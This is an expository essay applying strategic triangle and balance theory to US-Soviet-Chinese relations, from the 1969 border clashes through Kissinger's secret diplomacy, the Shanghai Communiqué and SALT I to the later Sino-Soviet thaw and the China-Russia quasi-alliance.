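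Alliances and disputes leave out most of what governments do from day to day. *The 1995-2018 Global Evolution of the Network of Amicable and Hostile Relations* (Askarisichani, Singh and colleagues, 2020) instead used news reports of about 8 million events between countries, each rated from −10 for the most hostile to +10 for the most supportive. About 8 per cent of the triangles were unbalanced, and these tended to become balanced, contrary to what Oishi and Sakuwa found. The figure is low partly because the paper included triangles in which some pairs had no recorded relationship, and did not count a missing relationship as a breach of the rules.

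None of this work shows the world settling into universal friendship or two camps. Belaza and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 5 to 15 per cent of triangles unbalanced from 1946 to 1999, with no downward trend. *Partitioning signed networks* (2018) also finds no convergence, but it finds more support for weak balance, a version of the theory in which three mutual enemies can also be stable. Under weak balance, the romantic triangle is the only unstable pattern of the four. Vaccario and colleagues conclude from the whole literature that balance better predicts which relationships will last than which will change.

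This counts against the pivot less than it seems, because an alliance is a far stronger commitment than Dittmer's amity. The United States and China had no alliance in the 1970s, so researchers who count only alliances as friendly miss the best-known romantic triangle. The tests show that states rarely ally with two enemies at once, but it may be much easier to stay on good terms with both without promising to fight for either.

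### When the three states are unequal

Pao's formula gives a superpower and a small island the same weight. Ho and Liu thought this was one reason it failed for Taiwan. When Washington had to choose, it tended to side with China, the stronger of the other two. David An, writing in Ketagalan Media (2018), made a similar point using balance theory. He expected better relations between the United States and China to improve relations between China and Taiwan, but doubted the reverse, because Taiwan is so much weaker than the other two.

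Chien (2005), in a thesis that Wu supervised, and later the political scientist Brantly Womack proposed a version that takes power into account. Narii gives the formula as

U(X) = Y·XY + Z·XZ − [(Y + Z)/2]·YZ

where Y and Z on their own stand for the power of those two states. Friendship with a strong state is now worth more than friendship with a weak one, and its hostility costs more. The relationship between the other two counts according to their average power.

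Suppose that A has a power of 10, its rival B has 7, and C has only 1. These numbers are purely illustrative. C is friendly with both rivals and so is the pivot. The scores are:

- A: 7 × (−1) + 1 × (+1) − 4 × (+1) = −10
- B: 10 × (−1) + 1 × (+1) − 5.5 × (+1) = −14.5
- C: 10 × (+1) + 7 × (+1) − 8.5 × (−1) = +25.5

C has by far the best score, but the states compare differently on what each would gain or lose if one relationship changed.

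| Change | A (power 10) | B (power 7) | C (power 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B make peace | +14 | +20 | −17 |
| A and C fall out | −2 | +11 | −20 |
| B and C fall out | +8 | −2 | −14 |

A and B have much more to gain from each other than from C. Peace with each other would bring A 14 points and B 20, while either would lose only 2 by breaking with C. A would gain 8 if C broke with B, so it cares less about having C as a friend than about keeping B and C from being friends.

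This leaves C, the pivot, open to pressure, though with these weights only A, the strongest state, can force it to choose between its partners. Suppose A tells C to break with B, and threatens to break with C if it refuses. C would lose 14 points by obeying and 20 by refusing, so it should obey. The threat is believable because A would lose only 2 by carrying it out. If B instead told C to break with A, under the same threat, C would lose 20 by obeying and 14 by refusing, so it should refuse.

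The formula also fits Ho and Liu's observation about Washington. A scores 10 in a marriage with B but −2 in a marriage with C, whereas Pao's original formula gives A +1 in both cases. A strong state that has to choose one partner does better with the stronger of the other two, even if that state is its rival.

Adding weights doesn't remove the basic weakness of Pao's scoring. The formula still adds up the relationships separately, so a country always raises its score by mending one, and three-way friendship is still the stable outcome. Someone also has to decide what "power" means. If it means the size of a country's army and economy, a small state will always look easy to drop. But a small state may supply something that both rivals need and can't easily get elsewhere, and then a weight of 1 is too low. If C's weight is 6 instead, dropping it lowers A's or B's score by 12 points, while peace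 between A and B would still raise A's score by 14 and B's by 20.

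## How the American opening to China worked, 1969–1972

In early 1969 the United States, the Soviet Union and China were each hostile to the other two. The United States and China began to reconcile that year, while China and the Soviet Union came close to war. By the summer of 1972 the United States had also improved its relations with the Soviet Union and was the pivot of the triangle.

### The border clashes and the Soviet hints of a strike

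On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops fired on a Soviet patrol at Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. They killed about 50 soldiers, according to Burr (2001), who edited declassified American documents on the crisis. Soviet forces retaliated on 15 March. The CIA concluded that China had started the first fight, and State Department analysts later suggested that Chinese leaders were trying to deter a Soviet attack by provoking a smaller one. This was risky because the Chinese might respond with further provocations if Soviet leaders refused to back down.

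Soviet leaders wanted talks on the border, but Beijing refused to hold them unless Moscow first admitted that the nineteenth-century border treaties were "unequal", like those Western empires had forced on China. CNA, an American research organisation, describes a Soviet strategy of repeated offers to negotiate, backed by increasingly provocative threats. Some of the threats were nuclear. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear weapons facilities. In the early 1960s, American officials had themselves sounded out Moscow about joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but the Soviets had not been interested.

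Burr leaves open whether Davydov was trying to frighten the Chinese, testing reactions to a real plan, or both. Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon the question was a curiosity and put the chance of an attack at less than even. Kissinger disagreed and wrote in a margin, "Soviets would not ask such questions lightly." Most American analysts agreed with Rogers. They thought an air strike could not remove the Chinese threat permanently and might start a full-scale war.

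Chinese leaders had dismissed the first threats but took the later ones seriously. On 27 August the CIA's director, Richard Helms, told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China. The next day, the Chinese Communist Party ordered the border provinces to mobilise. The order was partly about domestic control, since it also banned factional fighting and sent absent workers back to their jobs. In September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport, and within weeks the two governments agreed to border talks. Beijing had dropped its demand about the treaties, which CIA analysts took as a sign that it had "flinched".

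The Soviet threats therefore achieved their immediate aim. But they also gave Chinese leaders a strong reason to talk to the United States.

### Mao's American card

Mao had been unsure where the greater danger lay. In November 1968, three months after Soviet forces occupied Czechoslovakia, he asked a visiting Australian Communist whether "the imperialists" were going to start a world war. He thought both superpowers were capable of starting one. In January 1969 he had China's main newspapers print the inaugural address in which Nixon implied he was willing to improve relations with every country. Chen and Wilson, in *All Under the Heaven Is Great Chaos*, a collection of translated Chinese documents, call its publication highly unusual.

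After the March clashes, Mao asked four marshals to assess the situation. All four had come under attack in the Cultural Revolution, his campaign against supposed enemies within the party, but they had a reputation for practical judgement. In July they reported that the Soviet Union was a more serious threat than the United States, which was an ocean away, bogged down in Vietnam, and more concerned with Europe. But they doubted that the Soviets would attack soon, because Moscow would have to supply the war along a single railway across Siberia and would fear a second front in the west.

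They also suspected the Americans of wanting to sit on a mountain and watch two tigers fight. The suspicion was plausible. In late August William Hyland, a Soviet-affairs specialist on Kissinger's staff, wrote that a limited war between China and the Soviet Union would be "by no means a disaster for the US" and might even solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Kissinger called the analysis first-rate. But academic advisers to the State Department warned that a Soviet attack would destabilise Asia and Europe and strengthen Mao.

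The marshals' second report, *Our Views about the Current Situation* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 1969), written after Kosygin's visit, now argued that a Soviet decision to attack depended largely on what the United States would do. Soviet leaders were afraid that China and the United States might unite, and this fear made an attack less likely. China could therefore gain some protection by talking to the Americans, even without any American promises. The marshals recommended negotiating with both superpowers, by accepting border talks with Moscow and resuming the stalled talks with American diplomats in Warsaw when the time was right.

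One of them, Chen Yi, went further in *Further Thoughts by Marshal Chen Yi on Sino-American Relations* (1969). Chen argued that Nixon wanted to win over China because he needed it against the Soviet Union, so China should exploit the conflict between the superpowers. He proposed that China offer talks between ministers or even higher officials without insisting on settling the question of Taiwan first, and he admitted that his proposals were "wild".

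China was therefore trying to use the United States against the Soviet Union before Nixon went to Beijing to use China the same way. The marshals' reports don't prove why Mao acted, and Chen and Wilson consider the conflict with Moscow one of the most important reasons for his change of policy, but not a complete explanation. The conflict does explain the timing well, because the danger on the northern border had grown sharply by 1969, while the dispute over Taiwan was no closer to a solution than it had been for years.

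### What Kissinger told Moscow

Nixon took office wanting better relations with China. Within days he ordered officials to give "every encouragement" to speculation about it, according to the State Department's summary of its documents on China from 1969 to 1972. Nixon seems to have had the first impulse, with Kissinger growing more enthusiastic later. In August 1969 Allen Whiting, a China scholar, briefed Kissinger on the Soviet build-up and argued that China now needed the United States as a counterweight. Whiting also urged him to reassure the Chinese that Washington was not colluding with Moscow.

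Kissinger worried that Soviet officials were asking Americans about a strike on China to give the impression that Washington was in on the plan. He and Nixon agreed to make clear that the United States would not support a Soviet attack. This assurance did not extend to defending China. If war came, their contingency plan was to declare the United States impartial, call for negotiations and urge both sides not to use nuclear weapons.

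Meanwhile Kissinger was reassuring the Soviets. Nixon had arranged for him to meet the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in private and without the State Department's knowledge, according to the National Security Archive's selection of Soviet and American records. The two men met on 11 June 1969, and each wrote an account of the conversation.

Kissinger used the meeting to practise linkage, making progress on one issue depend on progress on another. In *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin June 11 1969* (Kissinger, 1969), he reported telling Dobrynin that relations could improve gradually during the Vietnam War, but that any massive change depended on ending it. He thought the Soviets could put pressure on North Vietnam because they supplied most of its military equipment. He mentioned more trade and a summit as rewards, but said there was no prospect of a summit until the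 war was settled. Dobrynin remarked that the Americans always seemed to link things. He also said emphatically that China was no longer an ally but the Soviet Union's "chief security problem".

Dobrynin's account includes a long passage on China that does not appear in Kissinger's memorandum to Nixon. By this account, Kissinger said that the United States would be glad to improve relations with China but would not side with either Communist power. Nixon was particularly anxious not to give Moscow reason to think that he supported China's anti-Soviet policy. Kissinger described the Soviet Union as America's main rival but said its leaders were realistic, whereas one could not judge Mao by rational logic. He said that if Washington and Moscow worked together, or at least in parallel, for the next 10 to 15 years, they could keep the world out of major wars until China had more responsible leaders.

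That comes close to offering Moscow a condominium, in which the two strongest powers jointly manage an issue without the others. Kissinger may have been exaggerating to please his guest, and Dobrynin had his own reasons to report a friendly conversation. But if the account is roughly accurate, Kissinger was offering Moscow the prospect of the kind of partnership Chinese leaders feared most, while Nixon was looking for a way to reach Beijing.

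### Signals through Warsaw, Pakistan and Romania

Washington and Beijing had no diplomatic relations, so their ambassadors had met in Warsaw, on and off, for more than a decade. China cancelled a meeting planned for February 1969. Over the following months Nixon eased restrictions on trade and travel, cut back reconnaissance flights over China and ended the regular American naval patrol in the Taiwan Strait. These steps required no Chinese concession in return, and they gave Chinese leaders evidence of American intentions that they could check for themselves.

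On a trip around the world that summer, Nixon told the leaders of Romania and Pakistan that he wanted better relations with China. Pakistan soon became the main secret channel. In October Kissinger used it to tell Beijing about the end of the naval patrol. In December Pakistan's ambassador, Agha Hilaly, told Kissinger that China had released two Americans whose yacht had strayed into Chinese waters, and that the release was a direct reply.

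The ambassadors met again in Warsaw in January and February 1970. At the second meeting, the Chinese invited the United States to send an envoy to Beijing. Hilaly then reported that Chinese leaders no longer saw the Vietnam War as an obstacle and no longer feared that the superpowers would join forces against them. American diplomats wanted to move slowly, but Nixon and Kissinger preferred high-level talks without preconditions, much as Chen Yi had proposed to his own government.

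A few months later American troops invaded Cambodia, and Beijing cancelled the next Warsaw meetings. Relations were still hostile enough for a crisis elsewhere in Asia to interrupt the talks. In October 1970 Nixon asked Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, to offer Beijing a secret envoy, and Zhou accepted in December. In April 1971 China unexpectedly invited the American table tennis team to visit. Later that month Zhou sent word through Pakistan that Kissinger, Rogers or Nixon would be welcome.

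The State Department's summary acknowledges that by early 1971 American officials were deliberately exaggerating the Soviet threat to China to speed up the reconciliation. They now had a reason to want Chinese leaders to stay afraid of the Soviet Union, whereas Dittmer advised that the pivot state should mediate between the other two.

### Kissinger in Beijing

Kissinger flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing and met Zhou from 9 to 11 July 1971. Before the trip, Nixon told him to play on three Chinese fears: the Soviet army, a revival of Japanese power, and what the United States might do if the war in Vietnam reached a stalemate. Nixon didn't want him to appear willing to give up much of America's support for Taiwan until it was necessary.

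Zhou pressed hard on Taiwan. Kissinger promised that the United States would withdraw the forces it kept in Taiwan for the Indochina war soon after that war ended. It would reduce the rest gradually, and faster if relations improved. These terms extended linkage to Beijing by giving Chinese leaders a reason to want a settlement in Vietnam and to be patient about Taiwan.

When Kissinger returned in October, he repeated these promises and his others from July. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XVII* prints the conversation. He said the United States would not advocate "two Chinas" or "one China, one Taiwan", and would not support a movement for Taiwanese independence. If Zhou could name any American encouraging one, Nixon would remove that person. Zhou asked whether the CIA had arranged recent pro-independence demonstrations in New York, and Kissinger replied that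 Zhou vastly overestimated the agency's competence.

Kissinger also told Chinese diplomats about his dealings with Moscow. Before the July visit he gave them news of the arms control talks, and he later reported a Soviet proposal for nuclear talks among five powers. In August 1971 he told Nixon that keeping the Chinese informed gave them "an additional stake in nurturing our new relationship". It also reduced their fear of a secret deal between the superpowers, although only Kissinger knew how complete his reports were.

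Most of the US government knew little about Nixon's effort to make direct contact with China's leaders. The departments of State and Defense had spent months discussing China policy without knowing about it. When Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked in August 1971 to take part in the deliberations, Kissinger politely refused. Nixon and Kissinger were making the policy by themselves, so for a while the United States came unusually close to being the single player that Dittmer's theory assumes.

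### Kissinger's rule for the pivot

Nixon announced on 15 July 1971 that he would visit China. Three months later, just before Kissinger's second trip to Beijing, the White House announced that Nixon would also go to Moscow in May 1972. In a conversation published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XIV*, Kissinger told colleagues that the Moscow visit was being announced as far ahead as the Beijing visit had been, and that they had decided to make the plan open "so that both sides knew". Each Communist government could now see that the other was about to negotiate with Nixon.

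In his memoirs, Kissinger explained that the United States should be closer to both Moscow and Beijing than they were to each other. As long as the two were enemies, neither could rely on the other against Washington, and each had to worry that Washington would come to terms with its rival. Each could lessen that worry by making itself more useful to the Americans. The United States didn't need to threaten anyone, but it had to stay on speaking terms with both, because if it joined one outright, the other would have no reason to compete for its favor.

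Kissinger tried to use this competition to end the Vietnam War. The State Department's *Editorial Note* transcribes a conversation on 14 February 1972, a week before Nixon reached China, in which Kissinger described his tactics to the president and called them "a poker game". He had offered to meet Le Duc Tho, North Vietnam's chief negotiator, in Beijing. If the Soviets then offered to host a meeting in Moscow, he could tell the Chinese that he had given them the first chance. Meanwhile he would tell Dobrynin that he was eager to meet the North Vietnamese in Moscow. He was sure the North Vietnamese would refuse to settle in either Communist capital, but he hoped Soviet pressure would make them keener to negotiate in Paris.

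In January Kissinger sent Zhou a message about a new American peace plan, hinting that China might help. The Chinese refused, replying that putting pressure on the Vietnamese on America's behalf was "absolutely impossible". Their ambassador in Paris looked embarrassed as he handed over the message, and when he delivered another stiff note in February, he served the American attaché a lavish New Year cake. Chinese leaders wanted to keep the new relationship without making concessions over Vietnam, where openly betraying a Communist ally would have suited Moscow well.

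Kissinger favoured China over the Soviet Union. On 14 February the White House eased its rules on trade with China to match those for the Soviet Union, but Kissinger shared intelligence only with Beijing. On various occasions he gave the Chinese sensitive information, including satellite photographs, and in this respect he treated them as well as he treated America's NATO allies. *The Kissinger Transcripts*, a book based on the records of his meetings, argues that his memoirs played down this tilt towards China.

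The United States had reason to lean towards China, which was weaker and more threatened than the Soviet Union. Kissinger recalled Zhou telling him that the troops who worried China were the million on its northern frontier. But this reason would hold only while the Soviet Union was the stronger rival. In a second conversation with Nixon, on 14 February, printed in Volume XVII of the State Department's series, Kissinger said they had to "play this balance of power game totally unemotionally". For the next 15 years, the United States would have to lean towards the Chinese against the Russians, but in 20 years Nixon's successor, "if he's as wise as you", would end up leaning the other way. Kissinger thought the Chinese were just as dangerous as the Russians and, over a historical period, more so.

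Kissinger therefore meant the United States to support whichever power was less dangerous at the time, not to form a lasting friendship with China. This differs from Pao's scoring, in which a state never gains by turning against a friend. Chinese leaders would have had good reason for caution had they known that Kissinger already expected a later president to side with Moscow, even as the United States was supplying them with intelligence.

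### Nixon's visit and the Shanghai Communiqué

Nixon was in China from 21 to 28 February 1972. On the first afternoon he met Mao at Mao's residence for just over an hour. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972) lists Kissinger and his aide Winston Lord as the only other Americans present. Rogers, the secretary of state, was not there. Nixon left most of the detail for his own talks with Zhou and Kissinger's talks with other Chinese officials.

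Before the trip, Nixon and Kissinger had planned to give China information about Soviet forces on its border, but only at a private meeting. Kissinger did so during the visit, with Nixon's approval. The National Security Archive (2004) notes that he gave the top-secret briefing to one of the four marshals who had advised Mao in 1969 to "play the American card". The briefing was more useful to China than a general promise because it described the Soviet forces across the border and showed that Washington was prepared to take a risk with Moscow by sharing the information.

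Taiwan was the hardest subject. The United States still recognised the Nationalist government in Taipei and had a treaty to defend the island, while Beijing claimed Taiwan as part of China. Neither side could accept the other's position in public, and Nixon said privately that they needed "some fuzzy language". He warned Zhou that too explicit a statement might stir up so much opposition in the United States that he could not do what he intended.

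Kissinger and Qiao Guanhua, a Chinese vice foreign minister, argued over the wording until 1.40 a.m. on 26 February. "I have reached the point where I am rejecting my own drafts," Kissinger said, according to another White House memorandum. In the final version, the Shanghai Communiqué, the United States acknowledged that all Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintained that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it. It did not challenge that position. It also restated its interest in a peaceful settlement by the Chinese themselves. It accepted the aim of eventually withdrawing all its forces from Taiwan, and in the meantime would reduce them as tension in the area eased.

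The communiqué's sentence on Taiwan worked because the governments in Beijing and Taipei both claimed to represent all of China, so the United States could describe what they agreed on without saying which government was right. When Taipei's ambassador, James Shen, asked why Washington had not challenged Beijing's claim to be the government of all China, Kissinger answered that the communiqué didn't say that. Shen still had reason to be uneasy, because the Americans had told Beijing more about troop withdrawals in private than they put in the text.

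Both sides could claim a gain, since Beijing had a public American commitment to eventual withdrawal from Taiwan and Washington had kept its treaty with Taipei. Zhou said on the last day that China had let the Taiwan question wait for 22 years and could let it wait longer. He apparently considered the new relationship worth the delay. In a statement obviously aimed at the Soviet Union, the two governments also declared that neither would seek hegemony, or domination, in the Asia-Pacific region and that both opposed anyone else who did.

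In Dittmer's terms, the relationship between the United States and China changed from enmity to amity at this point. The two countries still had no formal diplomatic relations and supported opposite sides in Vietnam. The label "amity" therefore depends on their shared concern about the Soviet Union and the end of their direct confrontation, not on general goodwill.

### The Moscow summit

After Nixon's return, the war in Vietnam put the new relationships with China and the Soviet Union at risk. In April Chinese officials complained that an American aircraft had entered their airspace on the day the Americans bombed Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port. On 8 May Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours and wrote to Zhou that he was not acting against any other country. Kissinger found the reaction of Huang Hua, China's ambassador to the United Nations, "restrained". The Soviets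 had a harder choice about how to respond, because their ships used those harbours and Nixon was due in Moscow two weeks later.

Soviet leaders received Nixon anyway, on 22 May, and the summit produced the SALT I agreements. Kissinger had predicted in February that Moscow had too much at stake to let Hanoi spoil the meeting. The Soviets had plenty to gain from the summit, above all recognition as America's military equal. They probably also did not want to cancel after Nixon's successful visit to Beijing, because that would have left China as the only Communist power whose relations with the United States were improving.

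In June 1969 Kissinger had ruled out a summit with Moscow until the Vietnam War was over. Three years later Nixon went to Moscow even though the war was still going on and the Soviets had not delivered a settlement, so linkage had failed in its strict form. Both superpowers had decided that their relations with each other mattered more than the war. They remained adversaries, but their relationship had softened and was now much better than the one between Moscow and Beijing.

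Kissinger went back to Beijing in June to report on the summit and to ask for help with Vietnam. Zhou remarked at the end that there had been few constructive exchanges. In July Kissinger told Huang Hua about a Soviet proposal for a pact between the superpowers against nuclear aggression, and said, "You are the only government with which we have discussed it." Chinese leaders could easily have seen such a pact as the beginning of joint Soviet-American dominance.

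## What the opening gained and how the triangle changed afterwards

By the middle of 1972 the United States held the role that Dittmer ranks highest, and Kissinger was sure the country benefited from it. In his memoirs he wrote that negotiations with Moscow that had been stuck for months began to move after Nixon announced, on 15 July 1971, that he would go to China. We can partly test this claim. If the opening gave Washington leverage, then after the announcement Soviet leaders should have conceded points they had previously refused, without having a better reason of their own to do so.

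### Berlin and the Moscow summit

West Berlin lay inside East Germany, so the Communist side could block the roads and railways to it whenever relations worsened. On 3 September 1971 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in which Moscow promised unimpeded civilian traffic. In return, the Western powers confirmed that West Berlin was not part of West Germany. The agreement came seven weeks after Nixon's announcement, and Kissinger counted it among the results of the opening to China.

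But Soviet leaders already had a reason to settle before the opening to China. In August 1970 West Germany's chancellor, Willy Brandt, had signed a treaty with Moscow accepting Europe's post-war borders, and his government would not ratify it without a Berlin agreement. The four powers had been negotiating since March 1970, and diplomats had worked out much of the text in secret before anyone in Moscow knew of Kissinger's trip. The opening to China may have sped up the last few weeks of talks, but Moscow would probably have signed anyway.

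The summit is better evidence for Kissinger. In early July 1971 the Soviets put off Nixon's proposal for a meeting that autumn. On 10 August, less than four weeks after Nixon announced his trip to China, they invited him to Moscow for the following spring. But Berlin could also explain the invitation. Moscow had been holding back the summit to get its Berlin agreement, which was nearly finished by August. Both motives probably played a part, since Soviet leaders can't have liked the idea of Nixon visiting Beijing without an invitation to Moscow. Even if the opening to China did bring the summit forward, that was a smaller achievement than getting Moscow to accept worse terms would have been.

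### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

The Moscow summit produced two arms control agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two missile defense sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

The dates don't fit the leverage argument. Moscow had agreed in principle to hold talks in 1968, and they opened in November 1969. The two sides deadlocked mainly over whether to limit defensive systems alone or offensive missiles as well. On 20 May 1971 they announced that they would limit both, eight weeks before Nixon revealed his plan to visit China. A defender of Kissinger could answer that the Soviets had already seen the American table tennis team visit Beijing that April. That visit may have influenced them, but it seems a weak reason to change course in a nuclear negotiation.

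The terms don't show much Soviet weakness either. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based missile launchers and the United States with 1,054. American leaders accepted this partly because the United States led in bombers and in fitting several warheads to one missile, neither of which the agreement limited. Both governments also had good reason to avoid an expensive race in missile defences.

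Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat who served on the American delegation, became one of the best-known sceptics. In *Détente and Confrontation* (1985), he argued that Soviet leaders wanted détente for their own reasons and that Nixon and Kissinger overrated the China card. Sergey Radchenko's *To Run the World* (2024) puts Moscow's desire for American recognition as an equal at the centre of Soviet policy. On this account, the opening to China could have influenced Moscow more, because a government that badly wanted Washington's recognition would notice when Washington sought better relations with its enemy.

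Moscow wanted American help against China well before the opening. In July 1970 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, sounded out his American counterpart about joint action if a third nuclear power, plainly meaning China, launched a provocative attack. The Americans declined. Some of Washington's leverage therefore came from the Sino-Soviet split itself and would have existed even if Nixon had never gone to China.

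### Aid to North Vietnam

Vietnam is the hardest case for Kissinger, because he most wanted help there. China increased its arms shipments to North Vietnam, although one would expect both Communist powers to reduce theirs if they were competing for American favour. According to figures published by the Chinese military historians Li Ke and Hao Shengzhang, China supplied 101,800 guns in 1970, 189,000 in 1972 and 233,600 in 1973. It sent no tanks in 1970 and 220 in 1972. Moscow continued to supply heavy weapons, including tanks and artillery that North Vietnam used in its spring 1972 offensive.

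The opening may even have increased Chinese aid to North Vietnam, because Beijing had to show Hanoi that it was not selling out an ally, and Moscow was eager to suggest otherwise. North Vietnam was the pivot of a smaller triangle, on good terms with two patrons that were hostile to each other, and both gave generously to keep it from leaning towards the other. Dittmer's theory therefore explains why Kissinger's plan disappointed him, when it is applied to this smaller triangle rather than to the one between Washington, Moscow and Beijing that Kissinger was watching.

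The plan had some success. Neither the Soviet Union nor China broke with Washington when Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbours, so he could escalate more freely than President Johnson had felt able to. Both also gave Hanoi unwelcome advice. The Soviet head of state, Nikolai Podgorny, went there in June 1972 to encourage negotiation, and in July Zhou Enlai suggested to Le Duc Tho that North Vietnam deal with the government of South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu. In October Hanoi stopped insisting that Thieu leave office before a settlement.

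By then North Vietnam's offensive had stalled with heavy losses, and American bombing had done great damage. The Americans had also conceded that North Vietnamese troops already in the South could stay there. These reasons are enough to explain the settlement of January 1973, even if Beijing and Moscow applied little pressure. Lorenz Lüthi's *Beyond Betrayal* (2009) rejects Vietnam's later charge that its allies had betrayed it. If the 2009 work is right, Kissinger got patience from the Communist powers but not the pressure he had wanted.

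Evelyn Goh's *Constructing the US Rapprochement with China* (2005) traces how American officials came to treat China as a "tacit ally" and used the Soviet threat to hold Beijing's interest. Her account offers another view of the bargain, in which the "Soviet card" that Kissinger played in Beijing mattered at least as much as the China card he played in Moscow. This view fits the record of 1971 and 1972 well, since China's leaders put off the question of Taiwan, which they cared about deeply, while the Soviets mostly agreed to things they already wanted.

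### A statistical test of the triangle

It is hard to tell from case histories whether a power changed its behaviour because of another's leverage or by coincidence. In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman (1990) instead used statistics to analyse three collections of event data, which score reported acts among the United States, the Soviet Union and China for hostility or cooperation. Each power acts towards the other two, so there are six flows of behaviour to track over time.

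Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each flow from the recent past of all the flows. For example, if earlier Soviet behaviour towards the United States predicts later behaviour and nothing else adds much, Moscow is following a routine. If earlier American behaviour towards Moscow improves the prediction, Moscow is reciprocating. If earlier dealings between the United States and China improve it further, Moscow is responding to the triangle.

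Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, found that the three powers' behaviour was a fairly stable mix of routine and reciprocity. They also found complex, asymmetrical connections among the three relationships. A change in one relationship could affect another without an equal effect in return, so the powers did not respond equally to each other's dealings. This is consistent with Dittmer's second condition for a strategic triangle, that relations between two states depend partly on the third, but it doesn't support his simpler picture of three players who all react by the same rules.

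The finding on reciprocity also offers an explanation other than leverage for Soviet cooperation. Washington offered Moscow trade, recognition and a summit in these years, and Moscow may have cooperated in return for these gestures rather than because it feared China. In their book, Goldstein and Freeman examined six cooperative initiatives between 1955 and 1986, including two by the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and Nixon's visit to China. They concluded that relations had improved overall despite repeated partial setbacks, and that a policy of making the first gesture and then responding in kind could work.

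The method can show that one series helps to predict another, but not that one caused the other. Event data also come from public reports, and the most valuable things Kissinger gave Beijing, the satellite photographs and the briefings, were secret. The test could therefore miss part of the triangle during the opening to China, when it mattered most.

### From pivot to partner, 1973–1980

The United States had difficulty as the pivot because each wing resented what the other gained. In June 1973 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed an Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, a milder version of the pact that Kissinger had described to the Chinese the year before. Chinese leaders disliked it anyway. Mao wanted a "horizontal line" of states against the Soviet Union, running from the United States through Japan and China to Europe, but Washington was still making deals with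 Moscow. In October 1975 Mao complained to Kissinger that the Americans were using China's shoulders to leap to Moscow.

Mao had a point, but by then détente between Washington and Moscow was faltering. Congress had tied trade with the Soviet Union to Jewish emigration, and Moscow rejected the terms in January 1975. Soviet and Cuban intervention in Angola that year, and later in Ethiopia, persuaded many Americans that détente had been a mistake. These disputes had little to do with China, but they weakened the relationship with Moscow that had made the United States a pivot rather than China's partner.

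President Jimmy Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, wanted to treat the Soviet Union and China even-handedly, but Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to lean towards China and won the argument. On 15 December 1978 Carter announced that the United States would recognise Beijing from 1 January 1979, break off official relations with Taipei and end its defence treaty with Taiwan. The following week Vance met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, expecting to finish a second SALT treaty, but Gromyko held back and they did not complete it until the spring. Vance thought the China announcement was partly to blame for the delay.

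American recognition of Beijing seems to have delayed a Soviet signature, whereas the announcement of Nixon's trip in 1971 seems to have hastened a Soviet invitation. One difference is that in 1971 Moscow could still hope to compete for American favour, but by the end of 1978 it had less reason to think it could win. In February 1979, just after Deng Xiaoping had toured the United States, China invaded Vietnam, by then a Soviet ally. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, Washington allowed sales of non-lethal military equipment to China.

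The United States was a true pivot for at most seven of the Cold War's more than forty years. If a pivot must have friendly relations with both wings, the United States held the role from the Moscow summit until about 1975. If it only needs to be on better terms with each wing than they are with each other, the period arguably lasted until 1978 or 1979.

### China's independent policy and the thaw

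China's friendship soon proved less certain than some American leaders had assumed. Ronald Reagan had campaigned in 1980 as a friend of Taiwan, and Beijing objected strongly to continued American arms sales there. In a speech at Tashkent in March 1982, Brezhnev acknowledged that China was a socialist country and offered to improve relations. That August the United States promised to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. In September the Chinese party leader, Hu Yaobang, announced an "independent" foreign policy in which China would not attach itself to any great power. Chinese and Soviet officials began regular talks the next month.

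For a few years China looked more like a pivot than the United States did. The superpowers were on terrible terms, and both were courting Beijing. But China was still hostile to Moscow over what it called three obstacles: Soviet troops along its border and in Mongolia, the war in Afghanistan, and Soviet support for Vietnam's occupation of Cambodia. It went on buying American technology and sharing intelligence with Washington, and its "independence" was mostly a way of reminding the Americans that it had a choice.

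Gorbachev removed the obstacles. In a speech at Vladivostok in July 1986, one of the initiatives that Goldstein and Freeman studied, he offered concessions on the border and announced the withdrawal of some troops from Afghanistan. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and Vietnam promised to leave Cambodia by that September. In May 1989 Gorbachev met Deng in Beijing, while student protesters filled Tiananmen Square.

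Gorbachev had already made peace with Washington, so for a few weeks all three relationships were friendly. Pao's formula leads to this pattern, but it does not account for what happened next. On the night of 3–4 June, Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, and the United States imposed sanctions. Events inside China had caused its most economically important relationship in the triangle to deteriorate. The Soviet Union dissolved two years later.

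The collapse of détente and the later Sino-Soviet thaw ended the United States' position as pivot. The collapse left Washington on good terms with only Beijing, and the thaw removed the quarrel that had made American friendship so valuable. Even before the thaw, American leaders had given up the position by leaning so far towards Beijing.

### The argument for a "reverse Kissinger"

The thaw between China and Russia never really ended. In *Assessing the China-Russia quasi-alliance*, Lyle Goldstein (2026) lists milestones such as large Russian arms sales to China from the mid-1990s, the first joint exercise they organised, in 2005, and an oil pipeline in 2011. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, China refused to supply finished weapons but gave Russia diplomatic and economic support. Goldstein calls the relationship a "quasi-alliance" because it includes regular exercises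 but no shared bases, standing joint command or promise of mutual defence. In Dittmer's terms, China and Russia are partners and the United States is the outcast.

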